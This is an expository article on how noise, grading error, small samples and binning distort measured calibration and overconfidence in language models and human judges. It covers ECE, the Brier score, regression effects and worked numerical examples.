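# How much measured miscalibration in language models is a statistical artifact of noise

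## What calibration measures and where random error enters

Calibration is how closely someone's confidence in a set of answers matches the share of those answers that are right. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days is calibrated if it rains on about seventy of them. Psychologists and meteorologists had studied calibration in people for decades before anyone measured it in language models. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976) reviewed the early research in *Calibration of Probabilities* and found that weather forecasters were well calibrated, while most other people were overconfident on most tasks, meaning they were right less often than their stated probabilities implied.

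*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results for language models. Across eleven models and six sets of questions, average confidence was 88%, but only 79% of answers were right. The paper also reports a hard-easy effect, in which overconfidence grew as questions got harder and models were underconfident on easy ones. Either pattern could reflect a fault in how models judge their own answers, but random error in the data can also produce such patterns. The paper calls a statistical artifact the most parsimonious explanation of the hard-easy effect in people.

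### The measures

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that every common measure of calibration needs a confidence score for each answer and a judgment of whether the answer is correct. The score is the stated confidence, *s*, which is the probability a model or person gives that the answer is right. Calibration means that answers given with confidence *s* are correct a fraction *s* of the time. The ten invented answers below are sorted by stated confidence.

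| Stated confidence | Marks | Share correct | Confidence minus share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | right, right, right, wrong | 0.75 | −0.15 |
| 0.9 | right, right, right, wrong | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| 1.0 | right, wrong | 0.50 | +0.50 |

A calibration curve plots the share of answers that are correct against stated confidence. With perfect calibration, every point lies on the diagonal, and points below it indicate overconfidence. In real data, stated confidence takes many different values, so analysts first sort the answers into ranges of confidence, or bins. Michael and colleagues used ten equal bins and an eleventh for answers with a stated confidence of exactly 1.

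The overconfidence score is mean stated confidence minus the share of correct answers. In the table it is 0.80 − 0.70 = +0.10, and a negative score would mean underconfidence. Psychologists also use "overconfidence" in other senses. In *The Trouble With Overconfidence*, Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish overestimating one's own performance, ranking oneself too high against others, and being too certain of one's beliefs. Being too sure that a single answer is right is both overestimation and excess certainty.

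Gaps of opposite sign cancel in the overconfidence score. Expected calibration error (ECE) prevents this by averaging their absolute sizes:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\lvert s_m-a_m\rvert$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n<sub>m</sub>* the number in bin *m*, *s<sub>m</sub>* their mean stated confidence and *a<sub>m</sub>* the share of them that are correct. For the table, the formula gives 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.22, more than twice the overconfidence score. Two psychologists used the same average in 1961 under the name "mean absolute discrepancy score", and Lichtenstein and colleagues complained fifteen years later that nobody knew the sampling properties of any such measure. Those properties matter because small bins push ECE upward even for a calibrated model.

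The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared distance between stated confidence and the result, with *y* = 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$B=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-y_i)^2$$

The ten answers score 0.268, and lower is better. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that this number splits into parts. With *a* for overall accuracy, and with each bin holding a single value of *s*,

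$$B=a(1-a)+\sum_m\frac{n_m}{N}(s_m-a_m)^2-\sum_m\frac{n_m}{N}(a_m-a)^2.$$

In the example, the Brier score is 0.210 + 0.068 − 0.010. The 0.210 depends only on how many answers were right. The 0.068 measures miscalibration, and the 0.010 is credit for resolution, which is how much the success rate varies between confidence levels. A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is little help in telling right answers from wrong ones. If the model in the example had stated 0.7 for all ten answers, its ECE would have been zero and its Brier score 0.21, but its confidence would have been the same for right and wrong answers.

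### Three ways to get a probability from a language model

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for an answer and the probability that the answer is correct. The stated probability can vary at random because a model normally draws each piece of its output from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can yield 0.8 today and 0.9 tomorrow. Models also round. Michael and colleagues found that 91.4% of the numbers from ordinary chat models were multiples of 5%, against 61.1% from reasoning models, which typically work through a problem at length before answering. The wording of the request also affects the number. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, kept 99 trivia answers fixed and asked for the confidence again in equivalent words. The stated confidence moved by 0.043 to 0.084 on average,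 depending on the model and the wording, and 4% to 9% of answers crossed a threshold of 0.8.

A second method reads the confidence from the model's internals. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and they assign a probability to each possible next token. The probability of an answer *y* to a question *x* is the product over its tokens,

$$p(y\mid x)=\prod_{j=1}^{J}p(y_j\mid x,\,y_{<j}),$$

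and researchers often take the *J*-th root so that long answers do not score low merely for being long. A related score, P(True), comes from asking the model whether an answer is true and reading the probability of the token for "yes". Because the researcher reads the distribution directly, the luck of drawing a particular token plays no part. Some randomness remains even so. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that token probabilities differ between identical runs, negligibly when they lie close to 0 or 1 and significantly between 0.2 and 0.8. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) traces such fluctuations to the other requests that a server processes in the same batch, and to differences in hardware and software.

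The text placed before the answer has a far larger effect. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept each answer and its mark the same and changed only the preceding text, for five models on four sets of questions. After the bare question, the token score averaged 0.149 and was below accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set. After the prompt that had originally produced the answer, it averaged 0.732 and was above accuracy in all 20. Changing the text thus turned underconfidence into overconfidence on the same answers. The shift is not random error, because repeating the measurement with the same two texts reproduces it.

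The remaining method is to ask the model the same question several times and use the share of matching answers as its confidence. If seven of ten answers match, the confidence is 0.7. This share has the random error of any small sample. If each new answer matches with probability 0.7, the share of matches among ten has a standard deviation of about 0.14. With three repeats, the number Meyer and colleagues used, the score can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. More repeats reduce the random error but don't remove mistakes the model makes consistently. In their experiment, all three repeats matched the original answer for four of the nine wrong answers from one model and two of the eight from the other.

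A calibration result is incomplete without the method used to obtain the model's confidence. On the same 99 answers from DeepSeek Flash, with the same correctness marks, Meyer and colleagues obtained an ECE of 0.029 from the confidence stated with the answer and 0.064 from agreement. When they asked the model in a separate call how likely the fixed answer was to be true, the ECE was 0.133, and the model looked underconfident by 13 percentage points.

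### From judgment to mark

Suppose someone asks a model which of the Monkees played the drums, and it answers "Dolenz". The model's underlying judgment, *t*, is the probability it would state without random error in its reporting. In this example *t* is 0.80, but nobody observes it directly.

Suppose the model's underlying judgment is 0.80 but it writes 0.85. The extra 0.05 is response error, random variation in the stated number around the underlying judgment. *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* (Juslin, Winman and Olsson, 2000) models human judgments the same way, as *s* = *t* + *e*, where *s* is the stated confidence, *t* is the underlying judgment and *e* is the error. The reliability ratio is the share of the variance in stated confidence that is not random error. If *t* varies across questions with a standard deviation of 0.15 and *e* varies independently with a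 standard deviation of 0.10, the ratio is 0.0225 / 0.0325, or 0.69.

The answer is then scored 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The true probability, *q*, is the long-run rate at which answers to a question of this kind are correct. Chance variation of single results around *q* is outcome noise, and its variance for one answer is *q*(1 − *q*), or 0.16 when *q* is 0.80. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the Brier score computed from single answers equals, on average, the mean squared difference between the stated confidence *s* and *q* plus the mean of *q*(1 − *q*). A model that stated exactly 0.80 on every question with a true probability of 0.80 would therefore still have an expected Brier score of 0.16 on those questions.

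Analysts partly choose what counts as "a question of this kind". Yang and colleagues count only repetitions of the same question to the same model, and they estimate *q* from a hundred answers to each question. Most studies have one answer per question and pool different questions. Budescu and Johnson (2011), in *A model-based approach for the analysis of the calibration of probability judgments*, object that pooling assumes a common probability for all the events in a group, which is doubtful when the events come from different domains. In rare cases, the true probability is available from another source. In LifeEval, a test built by Michael and colleagues, the model guesses a person's age at death and states how likely the guess is to fall within a given number of years of the actual age. They calculated the true probability from official US life tables, which removes outcome noise.

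Finally, the grader, which may be a person, another model or a simple comparison with an answer key, can mark a right answer wrong or a wrong answer right. In the trivia experiment of Meyer and colleagues, automatic matching failed on pairs such as "Dolenz, The Monkees" and "Mickey Dolenz (The Monkees)". After they checked the apparent mistakes by hand and dropped one disputed question, the accuracy of DeepSeek Flash rose from 0.86 to 0.909. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) explains, for a version of ECE, that wrong labels change the accuracy in each bin but not the confidence. Suppose that, in the table of ten answers, the one wrong answer given with complete confidence was actually right. Correcting that mark lowers the overconfidence score from +0.10 to zero and the ECE from 0.22 to 0.12.

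Human graders also disagree on some cases. *Do Small Language Models Know When They're Wrong?* (2026) compares models' decisions in educational assessment with the majority vote of trained annotators. For Claude Haiku, ECE was 0.051 where the annotators were unanimous and 0.209 where they split two to one. Some of that increase must come from unreliable marks, but the split cases are probably also harder, and there were only 213, so the difference can't be attributed to grading error alone.

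The steps of the chain add up exactly. With a bar for the average over all questions, *y* for the real outcome and *g* for the grader's mark,

$$\bar s-\bar g=(\bar s-\bar t)+(\bar t-\bar q)+(\bar q-\bar y)+(\bar y-\bar g).$$

The left side is the overconfidence score that a study reports. The right side contains the average response error, the average miscalibration of the underlying judgments, outcome noise and grading error. Researchers usually want to know *t̄* − *q̄*, but they observe only the total.

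### Random error, bias and the shape of the curve

Averaging repeated measurements reduces random error but not bias. *Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) used repetition to separate the two. Potash asked seven recent models for the probability of an event and, in separate calls, for the probabilities from which it can be calculated. A consistent model would give matching results. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the same average discrepancy, 0.26 in log-odds, or roughly 6 percentage points for probabilities near one half. Potash then asked some of the questions in three wordings and removed the variation between wordings. The remaining discrepancy was 0.11 for GLM, with an interval that reached down to zero, and 0.28 for Gemini, with an interval of 0.10 to 0.40. Averaging over several wordings would therefore remove much of the discrepancy for GLM but not for Gemini.

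Most of the error that persisted in Gemini was specific to the question, too high on some and too low on others, with only a small lean in one direction. Under the definition above, these errors belong to the underlying judgment, because asking again does not remove them. But they largely cancel when averaged over many questions, and they can look just like response error in a calibration curve, which makes them hard to classify. Anyone who calls part of a gap "noise" therefore has to specify what kind of repetition would remove it.

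Bias also tends to shift the whole calibration curve, while random error tends to flatten it. Suppose one model states 0.7 on half its answers and gets 60% of them right, and states 0.9 on the other half and gets 80% right. Its curve runs parallel to the diagonal, 0.10 below it. A second model states 0.6 on half its answers and gets 70% right, and states 0.9 on the rest and gets 80% right. Its curve is too flat, because accuracy rises by only 0.10 while confidence rises by 0.30. Both models have an ECE of 0.10, but the overconfidence score is +0.10 for the first and zero for the second. Subtracting 0.10 from every stated confidence would correct the first model but leave the second's ECE unchanged, because the second needs its high confidences lowered and its low ones raised.

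Medical statisticians routinely separate the two faults. Van Calster and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, distinguish calibration in the mean, which compares average predicted risk with the overall rate of events, from the calibration slope, which should be 1 and falls below 1 when predictions are too extreme. But a flat curve can result either from judgments that really are too extreme or from response error around perfectly calibrated judgments.

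If the underlying judgments were calibrated, answers with judgment *t* would be right a fraction *t* of the time. The question is how much of the reported gap would still appear in that case, given response error, outcome noise and grading error of realistic size. Answering it requires an error model, which is an explicit assumption about how random error turns underlying judgments into the observed data. Only the part of the gap that exceeds what the error model predicts is evidence against the underlying judgments.

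Michael and colleagues kept about 6,300 questions after cleaning. With that many, outcome noise moves average accuracy by roughly half a percentage point, so it cannot explain a nine-point difference in means. Response error that averages zero cannot explain it either. Errors biased in one direction could, and so could how researchers choose questions and how models choose answers.

Calibration curves are harder because they depend on conditioning, meaning the variable by which the analyst groups cases before comparing averages. One can group answers by stated confidence and calculate the fraction that were right, or group them by true probability and calculate the average confidence. Without error, the two procedures would agree for a calibrated judge. *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence* (Erev, Wallsten and Budescu, 1994) examines why studies of human judgment had generally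 found underconfidence when they grouped by true probability and overconfidence when they grouped by stated probability.

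## How error in stated probabilities creates over- and underconfidence at once

Most of the studies that grouped judgments by true probability came from research on how people revise their opinions. Participants judged how probable a hypothesis was from evidence that also let the experimenter calculate the correct probability. On average, their judgments were conservative, meaning too low when the correct probability was high and too high when it was low. Psychologists interpreted this as underconfidence.

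Calibration researchers asked people questions such as whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. Nobody can calculate the true probability that a person's answer to such a question is right, so the researchers grouped answers by stated confidence and counted how many were right. *Underweighting Alternatives and Overconfidence* (McKenzie, 1997) reports that people who stated 90% confidence were typically right 70% to 80% of the time.

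Erev et al. reanalysed three studies and found both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same data, depending only on the method of analysis. They then reproduced both results with a model in which people's judgments are calibrated but the probabilities they report contain random error.

### A worked example

Suppose a judge answers 1,000 questions, and the true probability of a right answer is 0.6 for half of them and 0.9 for the other half. The judge's underlying judgment always equals the true probability, but 20% of the time the judge states the other number.

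| | Stated 0.6 | Stated 0.9 | Mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| True probability 0.6 | 400 answers, 240 right | 100 answers, 60 right | 0.66 |
| True probability 0.9 | 100 answers, 90 right | 400 answers, 360 right | 0.84 |
| Share correct | 0.66 | 0.84 | |

The columns group the answers by stated confidence. Of the 500 answers stated at 0.9, 420 (84%) are right, so the judge looks overconfident by 6 percentage points. The rows group the answers by true probability. For the 500 questions with a true probability of 0.9, the judge's mean stated confidence is (400 × 0.9 + 100 × 0.6) / 500 = 0.84, so it looks underconfident by 6 points. The two groups share 400 answers. The first group also includes 100 harder questions for which the judge's stated confidence was too high, and the second includes 100 easy questions for which it was too low.

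At the lower value, the signs reverse. Answers stated at 0.6 are right 66% of the time, and the mean stated confidence on questions with a true probability of 0.6 is 0.66. Over all 1,000 answers, mean stated confidence is 0.75 and 750 answers are right, so the overconfidence score is zero, but the ECE is 0.06.

Research on language models nearly always groups questions by stated confidence. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), for instance, defines calibration this way. Researchers rarely know the true probabilities, which they would need to calculate the row averages. If a language model made the errors in this example, they would find it overconfident at 0.9 but could not see that it was also underconfident on the questions it was most likely to get right.

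### Why the calibration curve flattens

The general result follows from the model *s* = *t* + *e*. Let *t* have mean μ and variance τ² across questions, and let *e* have mean zero and variance σ². Assume also that *e* is independent of *t* and, for a given *t*, unrelated to whether the answer is right. The analyst sees only *s*. If *t* and *e* are normally distributed, the average underlying judgment behind a stated value *s* is

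$$E[t\mid s]=\mu+\lambda(s-\mu),\qquad \lambda=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}(t,s)}{\operatorname{Var}(s)}=\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+\sigma^2}.$$

The covariance is τ² because the error is independent of *t*, and λ is the reliability ratio. Now suppose that answers with underlying judgment *t* are right a fraction *a* + *bt* of the time, so that *b* is the slope the calibration curve would have without response error. Then

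$$P(\text{right}\mid s)=a+b\,E[t\mid s]=a+b\mu+\lambda b\,(s-\mu).$$

Response error multiplies the slope by λ. If the underlying judgments are calibrated, *a* = 0 and *b* = 1, so the curve has slope λ and crosses the diagonal at μ.

With the same standard deviations as before, 0.15 for *t* and 0.10 for *e*, λ is 0.69. If the mean judgment is 0.75, answers with a stated probability of 0.95 are right 89% of the time, and those with a stated probability of 0.55 are right 61% of the time. The ECE is about 0.04 even with unlimited data and perfectly calibrated underlying judgments. The normal model is an approximation here, because it puts about 8% of stated values above 1. If the distributions are not normal, the curve can bend, but the best-fitting straight line through it still has slope λ*b*.

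The size of the effect depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty as well as on the error. If the underlying judgments had a standard deviation of 0.05 instead of 0.15, the same response error would give a reliability ratio of 0.20 and an almost flat curve. A model can therefore look much worse calibrated on equally difficult questions than on a mixed set, with no change in its judgments or its noise.

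Stated values regress toward the average judgment for that set of questions, not toward 0.5. When the average is 0.75, answers stated at 0.6 are right 65% of the time and look underconfident. When the average is 0.5, answers stated at 0.6 are right 57% of the time and look overconfident. Klayman, Soll and colleagues (1999), in *Overconfidence*, warn that common analyses mix systematic psychological effects with statistical effects that are inevitable whenever judgments are imperfect.

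Researchers still often describe a flat curve as a property of the judge. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) asks people for the probability that a cell is a "blast", an immature blood cell, and fits a line relating the log-odds of the true probability, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), to the log-odds of the stated one. The paper calls a slope below 1 "over-extremity". The term correctly describes the stated probabilities, which are closer to 0 and 1 than the outcomes justify. It would describe the underlying judgments only if response error were too small to produce the slope.

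A calibration curve can also be flat without noise. McKenzie simulated a judge who compares two rival answers, X and Y, after assessing each separately. The judge should divide the confidence in X by the sum of the confidences in X and Y, but people often neglect the evidence about the alternative. The simulation covered 9,801 combinations and had no random reporting error. Calibration was perfect when the judge gave the alternative its full weight. When the judge ignored it, mean confidence was 0.747, expected accuracy was 0.630, and the calibration curve lay below the diagonal throughout.

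### The average at each true probability

Response error of the kind in the derivation accounts for only half of the original puzzle. If *t* equals *q* and the error averages zero at every value of *t*, then

$$E[s\mid q]=q+E[e\mid q]=q.$$

Overstatements and understatements cancel at each true probability, so grouping by true probability shows no bias. They did not cancel in the worked example because the judge had only two numbers to choose from, which made every error an understatement on questions at 0.9 and an overstatement on questions at 0.6.

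The ends of a probability scale have a similar effect. Suppose the underlying judgment is 0.95 and the error is +0.10 or −0.10 with equal probability. Half the time, the judge states 0.85. The other half, the error would bring the judgment to 1.05, but the judge states 1.00 because the scale ends there. The average stated probability is therefore 0.925. Juslin and colleagues write that errors at the ends of the scale "have only one way to go". In the two-choice questions they studied, the confidence scale runs from 0.5 to 1, so errors raise the average near 0.5 and lower it near 1.

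The calibration curve for such questions is flatter than the diagonal and crosses it near 0.75. Answers given a probability of 0.5 are right more than half the time, and some answers given a probability of 1 are wrong. Juslin and colleagues found this pattern in almost 40,000 responses from their own laboratory. A model that assumes calibrated judgments plus response error, with the size of that error as its only free parameter, fitted the data with a typical deviation of 0.03. The fit is good evidence that response error can produce the curve, but it doesn't rule out other causes.

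For language models, the upper end of the scale matters most. Mean stated confidence was 88% in the study by Michael and colleagues, and the 100% limit can only lower average stated confidence there. This would make a model look less overconfident than it is, so the limit could not have created the nine-point gap they found.

The average can also move toward the middle of the scale without any response reaching the end. Suppose the error acts on log-odds. A judgment of 0.90 has log-odds of 2.20. Adding 1 gives a probability of 0.96, but subtracting 1 gives 0.77, and the average of the two is 0.86, because the same change in log-odds changes a probability less near the end of the scale than toward the middle. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give this compression as one reason why the average of many people's forecasts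 is too close to 0.5. They note that it does not affect the median or, arguably, the average of the log-odds. In the example, the log-odds average 2.20, which converts back to 0.90. An analyst could therefore find underconfidence by averaging probabilities and none by averaging the log-odds of the same reports.

Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, place the error in memory. In their model, a person estimates the probability of an event by counting the remembered episodes in which it occurred, and misreads each episode with probability *d*. If the correct share is *P*, the expected estimate is

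$$P(1-d)+(1-P)d=P+d-2dP.$$

With *d* = 0.1, a correct value of 0.9 becomes 0.82 on average, while 0.5 is unchanged. Repetition cannot remove all the effects of random error because the misreadings shift the average itself. Averaging more estimates brings the result closer to 0.82 rather than 0.9.

Costello and Watts tested the noise model using the fact that, for any two events A and B, P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) − P(A or B) must equal zero. In the model, the biases in the four estimates cancel exactly in this sum. There would be no reason for them to cancel if people used a separate rule of thumb for each estimate. In two experiments, people's individual estimates were biased, but the sum was on average very close to zero. This supports random error as a cause of conservatism in people, at least for estimates of how often events occur. The experiments did not test people's confidence in their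 own answers.

Grouping by true probability can even make a perfectly calibrated forecaster with no response error look underconfident. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2014), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, describe a basket containing a fair coin and a two-headed coin. Someone draws a coin at random and flips it once, and a forecaster who sees the result gives the probability that the coin is two-headed. The correct answer is 2/3 after heads and 0 after tails. A forecaster who gives these answers is calibrated, because two-thirds of the coins that show heads are two-headed.

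The forecasts look conservative when grouped by which coin was actually tossed, but only because this grouping uses information the forecaster didn't have. The two-headed coin always shows heads, so the average forecast is 2/3 when the truth is 1. The fair coin shows heads half the time, so the average forecast is 1/3 when the truth is 0.

This holds for any calibrated judge with incomplete information. When average accuracy at each stated value equals that value, the covariance between *s* and *q* equals the variance of *s*. The slope of mean stated confidence against true probability is then Var(*s*)/Var(*q*), which is below 1 unless the judge knows every true probability. For any judge, calibrated or not, the slopes of the best-fitting lines in the two groupings multiply to the squared correlation between *s* and *q*. In the worked example, both slopes are 0.6 and the squared correlation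 is 0.36. Unless the correlation is perfect, the slope in at least one grouping must differ from 1.

### Whether noise counts as miscalibration

The algebra leaves open whether the overconfidence is real. *Overconfidence in Probability and Frequency Judgments* (Brenner, Koehler and colleagues, 1996) gives the example of a client whose lawyer puts her chance of winning at 99%. She may be justifiably upset to learn that he is right only 75% of the time when he expresses that much confidence. She has to act on the single number he gives her, so it makes no difference to her whether his errors are random.

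The same is true of a company that uses the judge in the worked example. If it accepts every answer the judge rates at 0.9 without checking, it expects 50 mistakes in 500 answers and gets 80. The extra 30 mistakes are real, even though the judge's underlying judgments are perfect. But if the company only wants to know how many of the 1,000 answers are right, the stated confidences add up to 750, which is correct. The noise causes trouble when the company selects answers by their stated confidence.

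A user who knows the error rate can correct the numbers by reading 0.9 as 0.84 and 0.6 as 0.66. This brings the ECE to zero but removes only part of the harm. In the normal model with calibrated judgments, response error raises the expected Brier score by the error's variance, σ². A share 1 − λ of the increase is miscalibration, which the correction removes. The remaining share λ is lost resolution, meaning that noisy numbers separate right answers from wrong ones less well, and the correction doesn't restore it. With the standard deviations used above, the Brier score rises by 0.010, of which 0.003 is miscalibration and 0.007 is lost resolution.

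Averaging several reports helps with both if their errors are independent. In Potash's error model, averaging over three wordings leaves a third of the variance due to wording. If all the response error in the example were of this kind, the reliability ratio would rise from 0.69 to 0.87. Asking a model once would therefore produce a different calibration curve than averaging three replies, even with the same underlying judgments.

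Brenner and colleagues also object to using the slope as a measure of overconfidence. If the same data show overconfidence in one analysis and underconfidence in another, they argue, the analyst has chosen the wrong index. The overconfidence score is the same however one groups the answers. In the worked example it is zero, so by this measure the judge is not overconfident.

In their own experiment, 39 people read short personality profiles and predicted how students with those profiles had answered questions about their habits, preferences and choice of occupation. Average confidence was 72.1% and average accuracy 59.6%, a gap of 12.5 points. Response error that averages zero cannot produce this gap, but the lower end of the scale could account for some of it, since a judgment near 0.5 can only be misstated upward. If these participants' response error was as large as Juslin and colleagues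 estimated in their own data, the ends of the scale would account for about 4 of the 12.5 points at this level of accuracy.

Response error does not explain some cases of simultaneous over- and underconfidence. Brenner and colleagues cite a study by May in which psychology students answered 72% of questions correctly. Their average confidence in single answers was 81%, but their average estimate of the percentage they had got right was 63%. Both gaps are differences between overall means, so the direction of grouping cannot explain them. The students apparently did not estimate their overall score by averaging their confidence in each answer.

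Budescu, Wallsten and Au (1997), two of whom helped develop the error model, devised a test of whether overconfidence exceeds what calibrated judgments plus random error would produce. In a new study, they found that it clearly did, so not all of the overconfidence there was an artifact.

Part of the disagreement is about what "overconfidence" means. Harvey (1997), in *Confidence in judgment*, observes that those who call overconfidence a regression artifact seem to mean something quite different from what cognitive psychologists set out to explain. The psychologists wanted to know whether people handle evidence in a biased way, but response error can flatten a calibration curve without any such bias.

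Calibration is a property of stated confidence, so for anyone deciding how far to trust a stated number, miscalibration caused by noise is real, not an artifact. That includes the lawyer's client, a company setting a threshold for human review, and a developer comparing the reliability of two models' reports. A developer can correct the numbers without knowing why they are wrong, as long as the questions and the amount of noise stay about the same.

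"Artifact" is the right word when someone infers from a flat curve that the underlying judgments are too extreme, or that training has made a model overconfident. The term also fits the apparent contradiction between the two traditions of research on people, since one set of judgments can produce the results of both. Such inferences can spread to other fields. Olsson (2014), in *Measuring overconfidence*, notes that writers on business and finance often cite psychological studies when they blame overconfidence for the failure of start-ups or the behaviour of investors.

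The word "artifact" fits less well for errors that recur. Juslin and colleagues regard regression caused by measurement error as an artifact, but they consider regression that would appear again in a replication more genuine. Satopää and colleagues doubt that the error model describes human forecasters at all, because they find it hard to believe that forecasters observe a true probability with independent noise. They suggest that forecasters differ mainly in the information they have and use.

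That criticism is weaker for a single language model's response error, because a researcher can run the same prompt many times and observe the variation directly. It still applies to the assumption that the model's average report equals the true probability, which researchers can test only by comparing reports with outcomes.

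## How binning and small samples inflate calibration error

Response error flattens a calibration curve even with unlimited data. Limited data are a separate source of error that inflates ECE. Suppose a model's stated confidence always equals the true probability, and a researcher tests it on a few hundred questions. By chance, the share of correct answers will be above the mean confidence in some bins and below it in others. These gaps tend to cancel in the overconfidence score, but ECE averages their absolute sizes. Kumar, Liang and Ma explain in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) that ECE on a finite sample is therefore above zero even if the real gap in every bin is zero.

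### The size of the chance error

Take 500 questions in ten bins of 50, with a true probability near 0.8 in every bin. The share of right answers in one bin has a standard deviation of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 0.057. The average absolute size of a normal variable with mean zero is √(2/π), about 0.80, times its standard deviation. The expected gap in each bin is therefore 0.045, and so is the expected ECE. With *M* equally full bins, *N* questions and accuracy *a*,

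$$E[\mathrm{ECE}]\approx\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{M\,a(1-a)}{N}}.$$

A perfectly calibrated model therefore has an average ECE of about 4.5 percentage points, and its ECE exceeds 6.3 in roughly one sample in twenty. If its confidence were spread evenly between 0.6 and 1 instead, the average would be about 4.2. The table gives the expected ECE, in percentage points, for a calibrated model with a 0.8 probability of answering each question correctly.

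| Questions | 5 bins | 10 bins | 20 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.0 | 9.7 | 13.1 |
| 500 | 3.2 | 4.5 | 6.3 |
| 2,000 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Halving the chance error requires four times as many questions or a quarter as many bins. The study by Michael and colleagues used about 6,300 questions and eleven bins, so its chance error is at most about 1.4 percentage points.

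The inflation also depends on the model's accuracy. With 500 questions and ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model that is right half the time has an expected ECE of 5.6 points, compared with 2.5 points for one that is right 95% of the time. A comparison of a hard test with an easy one could therefore show worse calibration on the hard test even if the model were perfectly calibrated on both.

Chance error inflates ECE less when the real gap in a bin is large, because chance then rarely reverses the gap's sign, and positive and negative errors cancel. In the 500-question example, a real gap of 2 points in every bin gives an expected ECE of 4.8, a gap of 5 points gives 6.2, and a gap of 10 points gives 10.2. Completely removing a real gap of 10 points would lower the measured ECE only from 10.2 to 4.5. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores* (2025) reports the same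 pattern in simulated models, where the bias was larger for better calibrated models and made measured improvements unreliable.

*The Confidence Trap* (2026) shows how sample size affects ECE in real language-model data. It reports ECE on 100 random subsets of each size from WinoBias, a set of 771 test items about gender bias. Mean ECE fell from 0.263 with 50 items to 0.240 with 500, a small change because the real gaps between confidence and accuracy were so large. The standard deviation between subsets fell from 0.038 to 0.008. The 0.008 figure understates how much ECE would vary between new sets of 500 items, because subsets of 500 from a pool of 771 share most of their items.

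The miscalibration part of the Brier score, often called reliability, has the same bias. Squaring keeps positive and negative errors from cancelling, as absolute values do, and chance adds about *M a*(1 − *a*)/*N*, or 0.0032 in the 500-question example. Chance also makes the bins' success rates look more different than they are, which inflates resolution by about 0.0029, and it lowers the term *a*(1 − *a*) by about 0.0003. These three errors cancel exactly, so the Brier score as a whole does not have this bias.

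### Gaps that wide bins hide

Binning can also make calibration look better than it is. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to 200 answers and gets 98% of them right, then assigns 98% confidence to another 200 and gets 90% right. In a single bin from 90% to 100%, mean confidence and accuracy are both 94%, so the measured gap is zero, although the real gap is 8 points at both confidence levels.

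Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, binning can never raise the measured calibration error but can lower it. For any set of bins, they construct a case in which the binned error is zero and the real error is at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1. They also recalibrated an image classifier and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images. The error was about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with more bins. Extra bins also add chance error, so when ECE rises with the number of bins, an analyst has to work out how much of the rise is due to chance.

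Averaging within a bin hides a gap between confidence and accuracy only if the gap changes sign inside that bin. If a model is overconfident at every value in a bin, dividing the bin more finely doesn't change its ECE. In the normal model of response error with a reliability ratio of 0.69, the flat curve's gap changes sign only at the mean judgment of 0.75, so ten equal-width bins would lower its ECE by less than 0.2 points. For smooth curves like this one, the upward bias in a sample of 500 matters far more than the downward bias from binning.

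Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, analyse the two biases together. They call the difference between the measured ECE and the true calibration error the total bias, and they bound it by a binning part and a statistical part. For equal-width bins, the expected total bias is at most

$$\frac{1+L}{M}+\sqrt{\frac{2M\ln 2}{N}},$$

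where *L* limits how fast accuracy can change with confidence. The first term shrinks with more bins and the second grows. The best number of bins therefore grows with the cube root of the number of questions, and the bound shrinks only with the cube root, so halving it takes eight times as many questions. Because the biases have opposite signs, the measured ECE is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the true error.

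The result is a better guide to how the number of bins should grow with sample size than to how many to use. With *L* = 1 and 500 questions, the bound is lowest at about 18 bins, where it is still 33 percentage points, though actual errors are usually much smaller. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) takes the cube root of its 3,000 samples to get about 14 bins, and notes that ECE can differ considerably between 10 bins and 14. But the cube root gives only the rate of growth, so the theory doesn't justify choosing 14 specifically.

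### Ways to estimate the curve

Every method of estimating a calibration curve borrows information from answers with similar confidence. The methods differ in what they assume about those answers.

| Method | What it assumes | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-width bins | The gap keeps one sign within each bin | Most answers fall into one or two bins that contain opposite gaps |
| Equal-count bins | Few answers share the same confidence | Bin edges split answers with identical confidence |
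| One bin per stated value | Each value occurs often | Many values are rare |
| Kernel curve, a moving weighted average | Accuracy changes smoothly with confidence | Accuracy jumps between neighbouring values |
| Isotonic curve, the best-fitting curve that never falls | Higher confidence never means lower accuracy | Accuracy really does fall somewhere |
| Logistic curve | The log-odds of being right follow a straight line | The real curve has another shape |

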